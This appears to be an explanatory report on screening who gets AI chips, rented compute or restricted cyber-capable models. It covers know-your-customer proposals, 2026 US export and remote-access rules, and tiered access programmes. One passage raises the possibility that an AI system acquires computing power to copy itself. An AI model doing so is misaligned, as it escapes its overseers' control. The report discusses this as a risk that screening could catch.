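# Screening Who Gets AI Compute or Model Access Under a Licensing Regime

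## What access screening is and who does it

Access screening means checking people and organisations before giving them powerful AI chips, rented computing time, or the use of an AI model with dangerous abilities. The gatekeeper, which decides who gets access, may be a licensing authority, a chip seller, a cloud provider or the company that built the model. Anyone who asks for access is an applicant and, after approval, a recipient. Banks have long run similar checks, called know-your-customer (KYC), to establish who a customer is, who controls it and what it wants the service for.

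Suppose an unfamiliar company asks a cloud provider to rent it a thousand AI chips for three months. The company is eight months old, can pay, and says it will train models for logistics. The provider would want to know who owns the company, where its money comes from, who will run jobs on the chips, and whether those jobs match the stated purpose. Registries and identity documents help establish who owns the company, but checking that the jobs match the stated purpose is much harder. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, note that a provider bills by the chip-hour, so it knows how many chips of which type a customer uses, and usually how the customer wants them networked. Privacy terms, and in some services the hardware design, prevent the provider from seeing the customer's code or data. Training a new model and running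 a finished one both take a great deal of computing power, and the provider cannot always tell from usage data which one the customer is doing.

Suppose a security researcher asks a developer for a model without its usual refusals on cyber questions. Before granting access, the developer must guess the researcher's intention from only a name, an employer and perhaps a record of published work. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can later see what the researcher typed. But finding a software flaw to repair it looks much the same as finding one to break in, until nearly the last step.

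### Chips, rented computing and models

The harm from a screening mistake depends partly on whether the gatekeeper can reverse it. A chip seller has its best chance to prevent harm before shipment. Egan and Heim observe that exporters cannot retrieve chips afterwards or control what the buyer does with them. The characteristic danger is diversion, in which licensed goods or access pass to a user or use that the gatekeeper did not approve. Mistakes are easier to correct under remote access, where the customer uses chips in someone else's data centre without taking possession of them, because the provider measures consumption throughout and can switch the service off. A developer that offers a model through its own service can likewise close an account. It loses that power if it publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, because anyone with a copy and enough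 hardware can then run the model without the developer's permission.

A licence is permission to do something, given by an authority with the legal power to forbid it. It normally names a holder, carries conditions and can lapse or be revoked. In AI policy, people use the word for permission to train a model, to release one, or to ship chips to a particular buyer, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion. A developer's approval of a customer is a contract rather than a licence in any of these senses.

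Screening the recipient also differs from testing the model and from inspecting requests. A test establishes what a system can do, regardless of who uses it. Inspection examines what a user has typed, but a request for working attack code may read the same whether it comes from a hospital's security team or an extortionist, and only information about the person distinguishes the two. Providers of rented chips typically have no readable requests to inspect, so they have to rely more on checking the customer.

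### Hidden facts, hidden conduct

Economists who study lending distinguish two problems that arise when one side knows more than the other. The first is adverse selection, in which the terms of an offer attract riskier applicants because the gatekeeper cannot see who is risky. For example, a bank that cannot tell careful borrowers from reckless ones may raise its interest rate to cover its losses. Careful borrowers then leave because their modest projects cannot earn enough to cover the higher rate, while reckless ones stay because they expect either to make a large profit or to default. The second problem, moral hazard, arises after the loan is made. A borrower takes a loan to refit a shop but puts the money into a speculative investment, and the bank, which cannot watch everything, finds out when the repayments stop.

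Adverse selection and moral hazard both carry over to AI access. A developer that makes every applicant wait six weeks and fill in forty pages may lose hobbyists and small charities while keeping patient attackers, and a cloud provider with unusually loose checks will tend to attract customers that stricter providers turned away. (A later section considers whether prices and deposits can sort applicants better.) Moral hazard appears when a recipient that applied honestly resells its access, starts using it for another purpose or grows careless with its passwords, which better application forms do little to prevent.

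One weakness of the comparison with lending is that a bank loses its own money when it lends to a bad risk, whereas a cloud provider that rents chips to one still collects the rent, and most of the harm falls on strangers. Checks against money laundering are a closer parallel, but their early history is discouraging. Egan and Heim recount that US banks largely ignored their reporting duties under the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, while regulators did not enforce them, and that reporting rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

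A gatekeeper can err by granting access to a dangerous applicant (a false approval) or denying it to a harmless one (a false refusal). False refusals are easy to overlook because no one files an incident report when a defender is denied the model.

The gatekeeper may be checking a customer, an end user or a beneficial owner. The end user is whoever uses the chips or model, and may not be the customer who signed the contract. The logistics company, for example, might sublet half its thousand chips. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if other names appear on its papers. Egan and Heim borrow a definition from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, which covers any individual who exercises substantial control over the company or who owns or controls at least 25 per cent of it. If five partners each owned 20 per cent, none would meet the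 ownership test, and a gatekeeper would have to show that one of them exercises substantial control.

### Where the idea came from

Proposals to license frontier AI (the most capable general models of the day) reached US politics in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. Microsoft published a blueprint that combined licences for highly capable models with know-your-customer (KYC) duties. In July, the policy researcher Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences to develop or deploy such models as one way to enforce safety standards.

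Egan and Heim proposed a narrower scheme, in which the US government would make cloud providers verify their largest customers, keep records and report high-risk cases. A provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and beneficial owners, and an outline of what the computing was for, and would check these against government registries. Grounds for a report included an unclear source of funds, strong links to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than current leading models need. Egan and Heim also considered the possibility that an AI system might try to acquire computing power to copy itself, which a provider could catch by requiring every customer to be a genuine legal entity.

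The full checks would begin at a threshold of total computation, set near what the leading models of 2023 had needed. Providers could work this out from billing data. Some invented figures show how it would bite. A thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second and busy 40 per cent of the time, get through

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

in ninety days. With a threshold of 10^25, a common figure in regulatory proposals, our logistics company would need about 290 days to reach it. Its three-month rental would end without the full checks ever applying. Egan and Heim accepted a gap of this sort. They expected most customers to fall either far below the line or well above it, and they left smaller but dangerous models to other safeguards. They worried more about structuring, the old trick by which bank customers split up deposits to stay under a $10,000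 reporting limit, and which an AI developer could imitate by dividing a project among several accounts or providers.

Congress has not enacted the licensing proposals. Customer checks got a little further, since a 2021 presidential order had already directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify account holders to help prevent cyberattacks. But two years after Egan and Heim wrote, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, could still cite only proposed rules under that order. Egan and Heim also hoped that a new federal register of beneficial owners would help customer checks expose shell companies, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it.

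### The argument over licensing

Al Ramiah and colleagues treat customer checks as one part of a system that could halt large training runs everywhere. Providers would refuse computing power above a threshold to anyone who had not been verified and approved. Chips would be licensed for a limited number of operations, after which the owner would need a new licence. The issuing authority could refuse one owner or, in a pause, all of them. Al Ramiah and colleagues think manufacturers could add this to existing chips through a firmware update within a year or so, but they rate that version's resistance to tampering as low and warn about forged licences. They also say that the political will for such a regime cannot be assumed.

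In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) support customer checks but not a general licence. Under their proposal, a developer would relax its safeguards for a verified virologist, keep them for a new anonymous account, and withdraw access from anyone caught trying to get round them. They consider licensing developers a poor fit because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to recognise it. They would rather presume a developer partly responsible when someone uses its system maliciously to cause grave harm. They do want licences for chips, each naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. They expect a voluntary moratorium to fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and no one could verify that rivals had stopped.

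Much of this disagreement depends on which danger people have in mind. If it is misuse, the user's identity is the right thing to check, and a general licence for developers adds cost for an uncertain gain. But KYC is almost irrelevant if the danger is that training itself produces a system its makers cannot control, because a well-intentioned laboratory with clean accounts could pass every check and still build such a system. Addressing that danger requires a power to refuse all applicants, including good ones.

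*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that liability measures such as insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards, and that because no one could pay for a catastrophe, only requiring permission in advance will work. This seems right for extreme cases, but the argument is weaker for an ordinary break-in whose damages a large developer could pay. The complaint about regulators' expertise applies to more than licensing. Egan and Heim expected cloud providers to know far more than the officials supervising their customer checks, and saw a risk that the industry would capture its regulator.

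Some people oppose both licences and checks. Hendrycks and colleagues, who disagree with them, describe a "hands-off" camp that would put no requirements on developers, sell chips to any buyer and keep releasing model weights openly. Its members argue that restrictions slow innovation and help China, that chip controls concentrate power, and that AI favours defenders over attackers. The last claim matters most, and Hendrycks and colleagues deny it for biological weapons and for attacks on critical infrastructure. Cost is a more modest objection but harder to dismiss. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, although they expected their own scheme to affect only a small number of customers.

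### Does any country license frontier AI?

As of early December 2026, no country appears to have a general licensing law for frontier AI, meaning one that requires a permit to train or release a highly capable model. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the largest models but does not require them to wait for permission. China comes closer, since companies must pass a security assessment and register before offering generative AI to the public there. However, that requirement depends on a service's potential influence on public opinion rather than the model's capability.

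The United States is hard to classify. *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that in spring 2026 the White House refused to let the developer Anthropic give more companies access to Mythos, a model with strong cyber abilities. In June the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Mythos 5 and a related public model, Fable 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling the models for everyone. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026). Executive Order 14409, also issued in June, told officials to design a voluntary framework that gives the government up to thirty days of access to a model before release. The government had still not published the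 framework by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as de facto licensing.

The term "de facto" is fair because officials in these episodes were choosing recipients as well as judging models. De Mooy notes that they have not published their criteria for approving organisations. Even people who favour licensing disliked the result. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it an arbitrary version of a regime that may well be necessary, with no formal testing or agreed threshold behind the decision. Neil Chilson, whom thezvi cites, objects that informal vetoes can be worse than formal regulation because they favour insiders. His objection is to secret discretion, so someone who accepts it could still support or oppose a published licensing law.

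Several such laws have been proposed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, single out Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, which would require government approval before an advanced model is released. Representative Pramila Jayapal would go further and license the companies. Her framework, which is not yet a bill, would require firms valued at $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress to do business, while smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill would instead let the Commerce Department block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it poses a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic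 Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. President Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

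Two narrower kinds of permission exist today. Export licences, which in the United States now come under the 2026 chip rules, cover particular goods going to particular buyers and destinations, and a domestic customer may never encounter them. Developers also run their own access programmes, often with tiered access, in which users who pass stronger checks get more capability or fewer restrictions. These programmes are based on contract, so a researcher whom a developer turns away generally has no right to reasons or an appeal unless the developer has promised them.

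## Checking who buys or rents AI chips

The logistics company that wants to rent a thousand AI chips for three months has to pass several checks by the cloud provider. A customer buying chips outright faces nearly the same checks, with closer scrutiny of the building that will house the chips.

| Point to settle | Evidence | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Certificate of incorporation, tax number, proof that the signatory can bind the company | Company registry, tax office |
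| Beneficial owner | Shareholder register, voting agreements, owners' identity documents | Registry, where it records owners; otherwise a bank or auditor |
| Location of the ultimate parent | Group structure chart, consolidated accounts | Auditor; registries in each country along the chain |
| Stated use | Project plan, staff, past work, contracts with the company's own customers | Those customers, in part; often no one until work starts |
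| Plausibility of the order | Revenue, funding, electricity and network contracts | Bank, utility, the provider's engineers |
| Resellers and end users | List of sub-customers, contract terms on subletting | The reseller; the provider only for its direct customers |
| Security of the site | Guards, locks, visitor and server logs | An inspector on the spot |
| Records | Dated copies of everything above | The export authority, in an audit |

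### Comparing the application with the facts

A company can be legally registered without doing any business. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* relays a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a Chinese company that the US Commerce Department had cleared to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. The newspaper found no staff or office equipment at the company's listed address, and the property managers had no record of it. Company records linked its owners to a private equity firm under US restrictions, and two analysts suspected that New Matrix was a front. These findings don't prove that the approval was wrong, but a site visit and a registry search are cheap, and a gatekeeper could do both before approving anyone.

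Ownership is harder to check. FinCEN's 25 per cent test would miss smaller stakes that may matter for chips. Under the newest US rule, exporters must ask whether people in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of a foreign data centre's customers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but it then suspended the change until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). During the suspension, an unlisted subsidiary did not automatically share its owner's restrictions.

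The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the ownership chain, whereas the beneficial owner is a person, and they can be in different countries. Suppose the logistics company belongs to a Singapore holding company, which belongs to a firm in Shenzhen, whose main shareholder lives in Canada. The US rules go by the ultimate parent, which here is the Shenzhen firm.

The provider cannot observe the stated use before the work begins, but it can compare the story with the order. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chip rents for $3 an hour. The order then costs

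1,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days × $3 = $6.48 million.

If the company has raised only $2 million, someone else is probably paying, and the provider should find out who. The provider can also check whether the layout of the order fits the stated use. Training one large model requires very fast links between chips, while many small route-planning jobs do not, so a request for a thousand tightly linked chips would not fit a plan to run small jobs well. Honest companies also over-order when chips are scarce, so a mismatch is a reason to ask questions but not, by itself, a reason to refuse.

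Someone who buys chips also needs enough electricity to run them. If each chip needs a kilowatt, including cooling (again an invented figure), an order for 10,000 requires a 10-megawatt supply, and the local utility can confirm whether the buyer has it. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose both their chip imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could then compare the two themselves.

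Resellers make these checks harder. One company may own the chips in a data centre while others own the building, guard it and use the computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, recognised this in guidance on an earlier scheme and told the owner of the chips to apply. That owner knows its direct tenants but depends on them for the names of anyone they sublet to.

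Site security matters most when the customer takes possession of the chips, because guards can prevent the theft of servers but not the sharing of a password by someone renting access. US export rules require companies to keep records for five years, so investigators can compare what a buyer originally said with what later happened.

### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

Until January 2026, US officials reviewed applications to send advanced AI chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning they expected to refuse them. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for some older chips. To qualify, a chip must have total processing performance (TPP, the measure of computing power in US export rules) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify.

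The change covers only exports from the United States to end users in China and Macau. A Shanghai company's subsidiary in Malaysia still faces the presumption of denial, so the policy treats it more strictly than its parent.

The exporter, rather than the buyer under scrutiny, applies for the licence. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and explain how the buyer checks its own customers. It must confirm that no military or intelligence user, weapons programme or blacklisted firm will get the chips or use them remotely. It must also list any intended remote end users that are located in, or whose ultimate parent is located in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. A buyer that rents out the chips must promise not to pass model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. That promise is hard to keep because the provider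 usually cannot see what its tenants are training.

Before any shipment leaves, a US laboratory with no stake in the deal must test a sample and confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed. But most of the information about the customer comes from the buyer through the seller, and both want the sale to go through. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications, using whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

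The rule also caps exports of a chip to China and Macau at 50 per cent of what customers in the United States have received for domestic use. The rule's introduction uses units shipped and its legal text uses total TPP, but the two measures are equivalent for a single model of chip. For example, if American customers had received a million H200s, at most 500,000 could go to China and Macau. The cap limits how much computing power bad buyers could obtain through mistaken approvals, but it does not help identify those buyers.

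### Which licences followed

Licensing records are normally confidential, but in November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published some. They show approvals for nearly 879,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Tencent was approved for 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000.

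Those four companies, which account for 31 per cent of the total, are all on a Pentagon list of firms that it links to China's military. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, but the other three were formally added only in June 2026, after the approvals. The January rule uses its own definition of a military end user and does not mention the Pentagon's list, so even the Tencent approval did not necessarily break it.

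Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that officials conducted any serious security review of these buyers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals. In response to the committee's disclosures, Nvidia said the process took more than half a year and imposed strict conditions. The records support neither side completely. Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for, but Alibaba got 75,000 chips out of roughly 950,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

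China's import policy held up many H200 chips that American officials had already approved. In July Kessler told Congress that exports of H200s to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Chips arrived in August under case-by-case import licences from Beijing, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of the H200 and related chips for the quarter ending on 25 October, but in November it said it had stopped shipping them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

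### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could use advanced chips without importing them. Firms in Southeast Asia could buy the chips legally and rent them out to Chinese customers, as the policy analyst Paul Triolo told Pak (2026) in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*. BIS targeted this practice with an interim final rule, which has been in force since 19 November 2026 and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

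The rule concerns restricted companies, meaning those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips or servers if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing power to or for restricted companies. Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips concerned. BIS decides these applications case by case.

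"Knowledge" here includes awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. Exporters cannot protect themselves by not asking, because they must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks and keep it on file. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, and the exporter goes ahead without resolving the doubt, BIS will presume that the exporter knew.

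The words "to or for" extend the duty to customers of customers. For example, an Australian company might rent the chips to train a model for a Chinese client. According to Holland & Knight, BIS counts that as access for the Chinese company, so an exporter with reason to know of the arrangement needs a licence.

Splitting an order between neighbouring sites does not avoid the threshold. BIS adds together linked data centres, which are sites networked so that they share resources and workloads as a unified whole. (A customer that divides its work among unconnected providers is harder to catch, as a later section describes.)

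The licence requirement can also arise after delivery. A data centre in Thailand might install chips for local firms and later rent computing power above the threshold to restricted companies. BIS treats that change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence even if it did not import the chips. When a sale needs no licence, the exporter must warn the recipient that a later change of use could require one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres already providing this much computing power to restricted companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

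The rule's one exclusion is for computing used only by commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for shoppers and social media users. It does not cover systems that generate new content, and anyone relying on it must report the arrangement to BIS. The exclusion depends more than any other part of the rule on what the chips are doing, so a provider that cannot inspect its tenants' jobs has to rely mostly on what they report.

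The rule separately requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the use. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable and can add more countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report naming the parties, the destination and the chips. Holland & Knight also list a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for deals that involve only certain pre-approved entities.

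Within days, the rule led the Chinese developer Moonshot AI to cancel a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Haishi Li, an economist whom Pak interviewed, expects higher costs to slow Chinese AI firms, but he also thinks the restrictions are "great news" for Chinese chipmakers, which now have the home market to themselves.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

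A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, equates the threshold with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, which implies about 16,000 TPP for each:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

A chip just under the January rule's ceiling of 21,000 TPP would bring the number down to about 571.

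The logistics company from the earlier example wants 1,000 chips, each performing 10^15 (1,000 trillion) operations a second. If the chips work on 16-bit numbers, each has a TPP of 16,000, and the order totals 16 million. If the company had a parent in Shenzhen, the order would put its data centre over the TPP threshold on the first day. The same order would not have triggered the full checks that Egan and Heim proposed, because three months of work would fall short of the earlier example's threshold of 10^25 operations. TPP measures capacity rather than total computation, so renting the chips for a week counts as much as renting them for a year.

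The reverse also holds. A tenant that stays at 750 chips, busy 40 per cent of the time, would reach 10^25 operations in

10^25 ÷ (750 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 33 million seconds,

or about 386 days. A patient developer could therefore do a substantial amount of training without anyone needing a licence.

The limit is still much tighter than the one Nvidia had set. Earlier in November the company told data centre operators that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. If "business" means chips in use, a data centre with 100,000 H200s could have rented 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 65 times the new threshold.

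### Single licences, trusted data centres and country tiers

Both 2026 rules rely mainly on licences for individual transactions, so reviewers can consider the actual buyer, site and quantity, and refuse or reduce the order. This process is slow and requires enough staff with enough time. Reviewers who see one deal at a time may also miss patterns across many deals.

An alternative is to vet a data centre thoroughly once and then let suppliers ship to it without a new licence each time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted this approach in October 2024, when its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended an older scheme for trusted buyers to data centres. In January 2025 BIS split the data centre scheme in two (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). Companies from the United States and certain allied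 countries could get a single approval to build almost anywhere. These companies had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and partner countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country elsewhere. Other companies could get approval for named locations up to a set size.

When a gatekeeper approves a data centre in advance, one deep check covers many shipments, which makes inspections and regular reports practical. But a mistaken approval lets every later shipment through until someone notices the mistake. Advance approval also suits big operators better than a newcomer that wants a single order. The November rule removed the data centre scheme but kept the general scheme for trusted buyers.

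Country tiers save even more work, because the destination largely determines the licensing decision. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, buyers in 18 allied countries could receive unlimited chips unless they had a parent company in an embargoed country. Embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries had a default allocation of 790 million TPP each, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), or about 49,000 H200-class chips. A buyer in these countries could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,680 chips, under an exception for small orders.

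Country tiers are predictable, but a national allocation treats a university and a shell company in the same country alike unless officials add individual checks. Tiers also give smugglers a reason to route orders through better-treated countries. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, so no one can say how many bad buyers its tiers would have stopped.

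The present system uses country lists to decide which transactions need a licence, then reviews those transactions individually. This seems sensible, because geography is an easy way to decide where to look first, and individual review can catch differences between buyers in the same country. But for large operators that order every few months, repeating the whole check each time mostly uses up reviewers' hours, and BIS may come to regret its recent removal of the scheme.

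### The unfinished rule for American clouds

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign customers of US cloud companies, under a 2021 presidential order on cyberattacks. Providers would have had to verify the identities of those customers and their beneficial owners, and to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with malicious hacking. A year later, *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data* (Harrell, 2025) still described the requirements as a draft. As of early December 2026 the department appears not to have issued a final version.

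WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November rule as applying to hardware sent to foreign countries. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia can trigger a licence requirement, but one that rents the same chips in Virginia seems to fall outside the rule. The 2024 proposal would have covered the customer in Virginia.

### Objections to the chip rules

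Lawyers question whether BIS had the power to regulate remote access. Export law covers goods, software and technology, and BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. The House has passed the bill (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*), but it has not become law.

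BIS can reply that the rule regulates chips, which remain subject to US export law after they leave the country, and that restricting the use of exported goods is not new. This argument is stronger for new shipments than for services already running. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would give relief from.

BIS also claims that some past arrangements were already illegal. In October 2023 it restricted exports "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters. It now says those words always applied if the Chinese company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing and that companies reasonably thought renting was lawful. Operators have a reason not to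 review their old contracts, because they may find an offence that BIS wants them to report.

The rule also raises a privacy concern, because a foreign data centre has to tell its supplier who owns its customers, and the supplier may have to tell the US government. Some customers will have honest reasons to keep a rental secret, and local law may forbid the operator to disclose it. If the operator stays silent for such a reason, its silence still raises the presumption that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. However, disclosing who owns a customer is much less intrusive than disclosing the contents of the customer's work. An independent auditor could perhaps inspect the customer list and certify the result without passing on names, but it is uncertain whether BIS would accept that.

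BIS's estimate of the paperwork is hard to believe. It expected the January rule to produce about 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. Nobody can trace a chain of owners across three countries in that time, let alone check a buyer's security or its customers. The November rule requires still more, because exporters must ask about a data centre's customers and sometimes about those customers' clients. This much checking is easier to justify for an order of 10,000 chips than for one just over the threshold. BIS could raise the threshold, or let several suppliers rely on one recent check of the same data centre. Neither change would help much with a customer that deliberately hides its owners.

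A more basic objection to using headquarters as the trigger is that a customer's headquarters reveals little about its intentions. A data centre comes under the licence requirement if it rents 1,000 chips to a Chinese online grocer for a shopping chatbot, but not if it rents them to a criminal group's shell company in an unlisted country. Supporters can answer that the rule is meant to limit the computing power available to China and other embargoed countries, so the parent company's location is relevant. Location is also much easier to establish than intent, although owners can move a headquarters or put a friend's name on the shares.

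Case-by-case review should make the screening less crude, because officials can examine the grocer and approve it. This works only if they actually examine each case, and the approval of New Matrix gives reason to doubt that they do.

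## Checking who may use a restricted model

A developer deciding who may use a dangerous model has far more applicants than a chip seller, and most of them pay much less. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thorough check takes 100 hours of a reviewer's time and costs $6,000. That is under 0.1 per cent of the logistics company's $6.48 million rental, but 25 times the annual revenue from a $20-a-month subscriber. The developer therefore has to automate most of the checking or limit the model to a few customers who justify a manual review. OpenAI has automated identity checks for individuals, while Anthropic has mostly chosen a small number of organisations itself.

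Reviewers also have less time to notice a mistake. Chips take weeks to deliver and install, but an approved user can start using a model immediately. Anthropic found that Mythos took 31 minutes to write attack code for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). An attack could be over before a reviewer reads the logs the next morning.

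The developer's main advantage is that it can withhold some of a model's abilities and leave the rest. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. They passed most questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted. Only people who need the blocked abilities have to be vetted, so there are far fewer applicants.

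### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. The company acknowledged in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions on ambiguous requests had obstructed honest security work, so it decided to find out more about the people making them.

OpenAI's programme began with identity checks for individuals and invitation-only access for teams that wanted more permissive models. OpenAI later added tiers and gave the highest one access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained further for security work. Existing members could move up by giving more evidence that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

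The programme is now part of a product called Daybreak, which has tiers named Blue and Red. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's guide to Daybreak listed the following access for some of its models.

| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | – | Individuals and organisations | Businesses and other organisations, not individuals |
| Intended work | Secure coding, code review, patching | Malware analysis, incident response, sorting reported flaws | Authorised attacks on systems, controlled research into flaws |
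| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Usually standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

As an exception, Blue users in an organisation that has Red approval also get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra. What a user can do therefore depends partly on the employer's status.

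A refusal can come from a classifier that stops the request or from the model itself, which OpenAI has trained to decline some tasks. Trusted access mainly relaxes the classifiers. With the specialised cyber models, the model itself also declines fewer security tasks. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to be more permissive on security work than ordinary GPT-5.5 but not much more capable, so approved users were getting permission to use abilities that the public model already had.

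Some limits remain after approval. In May OpenAI said it would still block trusted users from stealing credentials, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems. Daybreak members also may not resell their access or build it into a product for their own customers. Within an approved organisation, the extra permissions stay off until an administrator enables them for particular staff or projects. This reduces the number of people who could misuse them, but it relies on the administrator to choose well.

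### Identity cards and hardware keys

Individuals must pass a government ID check and KYC checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must also be at least 18, have a paid plan and turn on Advanced Account Security, OpenAI's stricter login system. At least one login method must be a physical security key.

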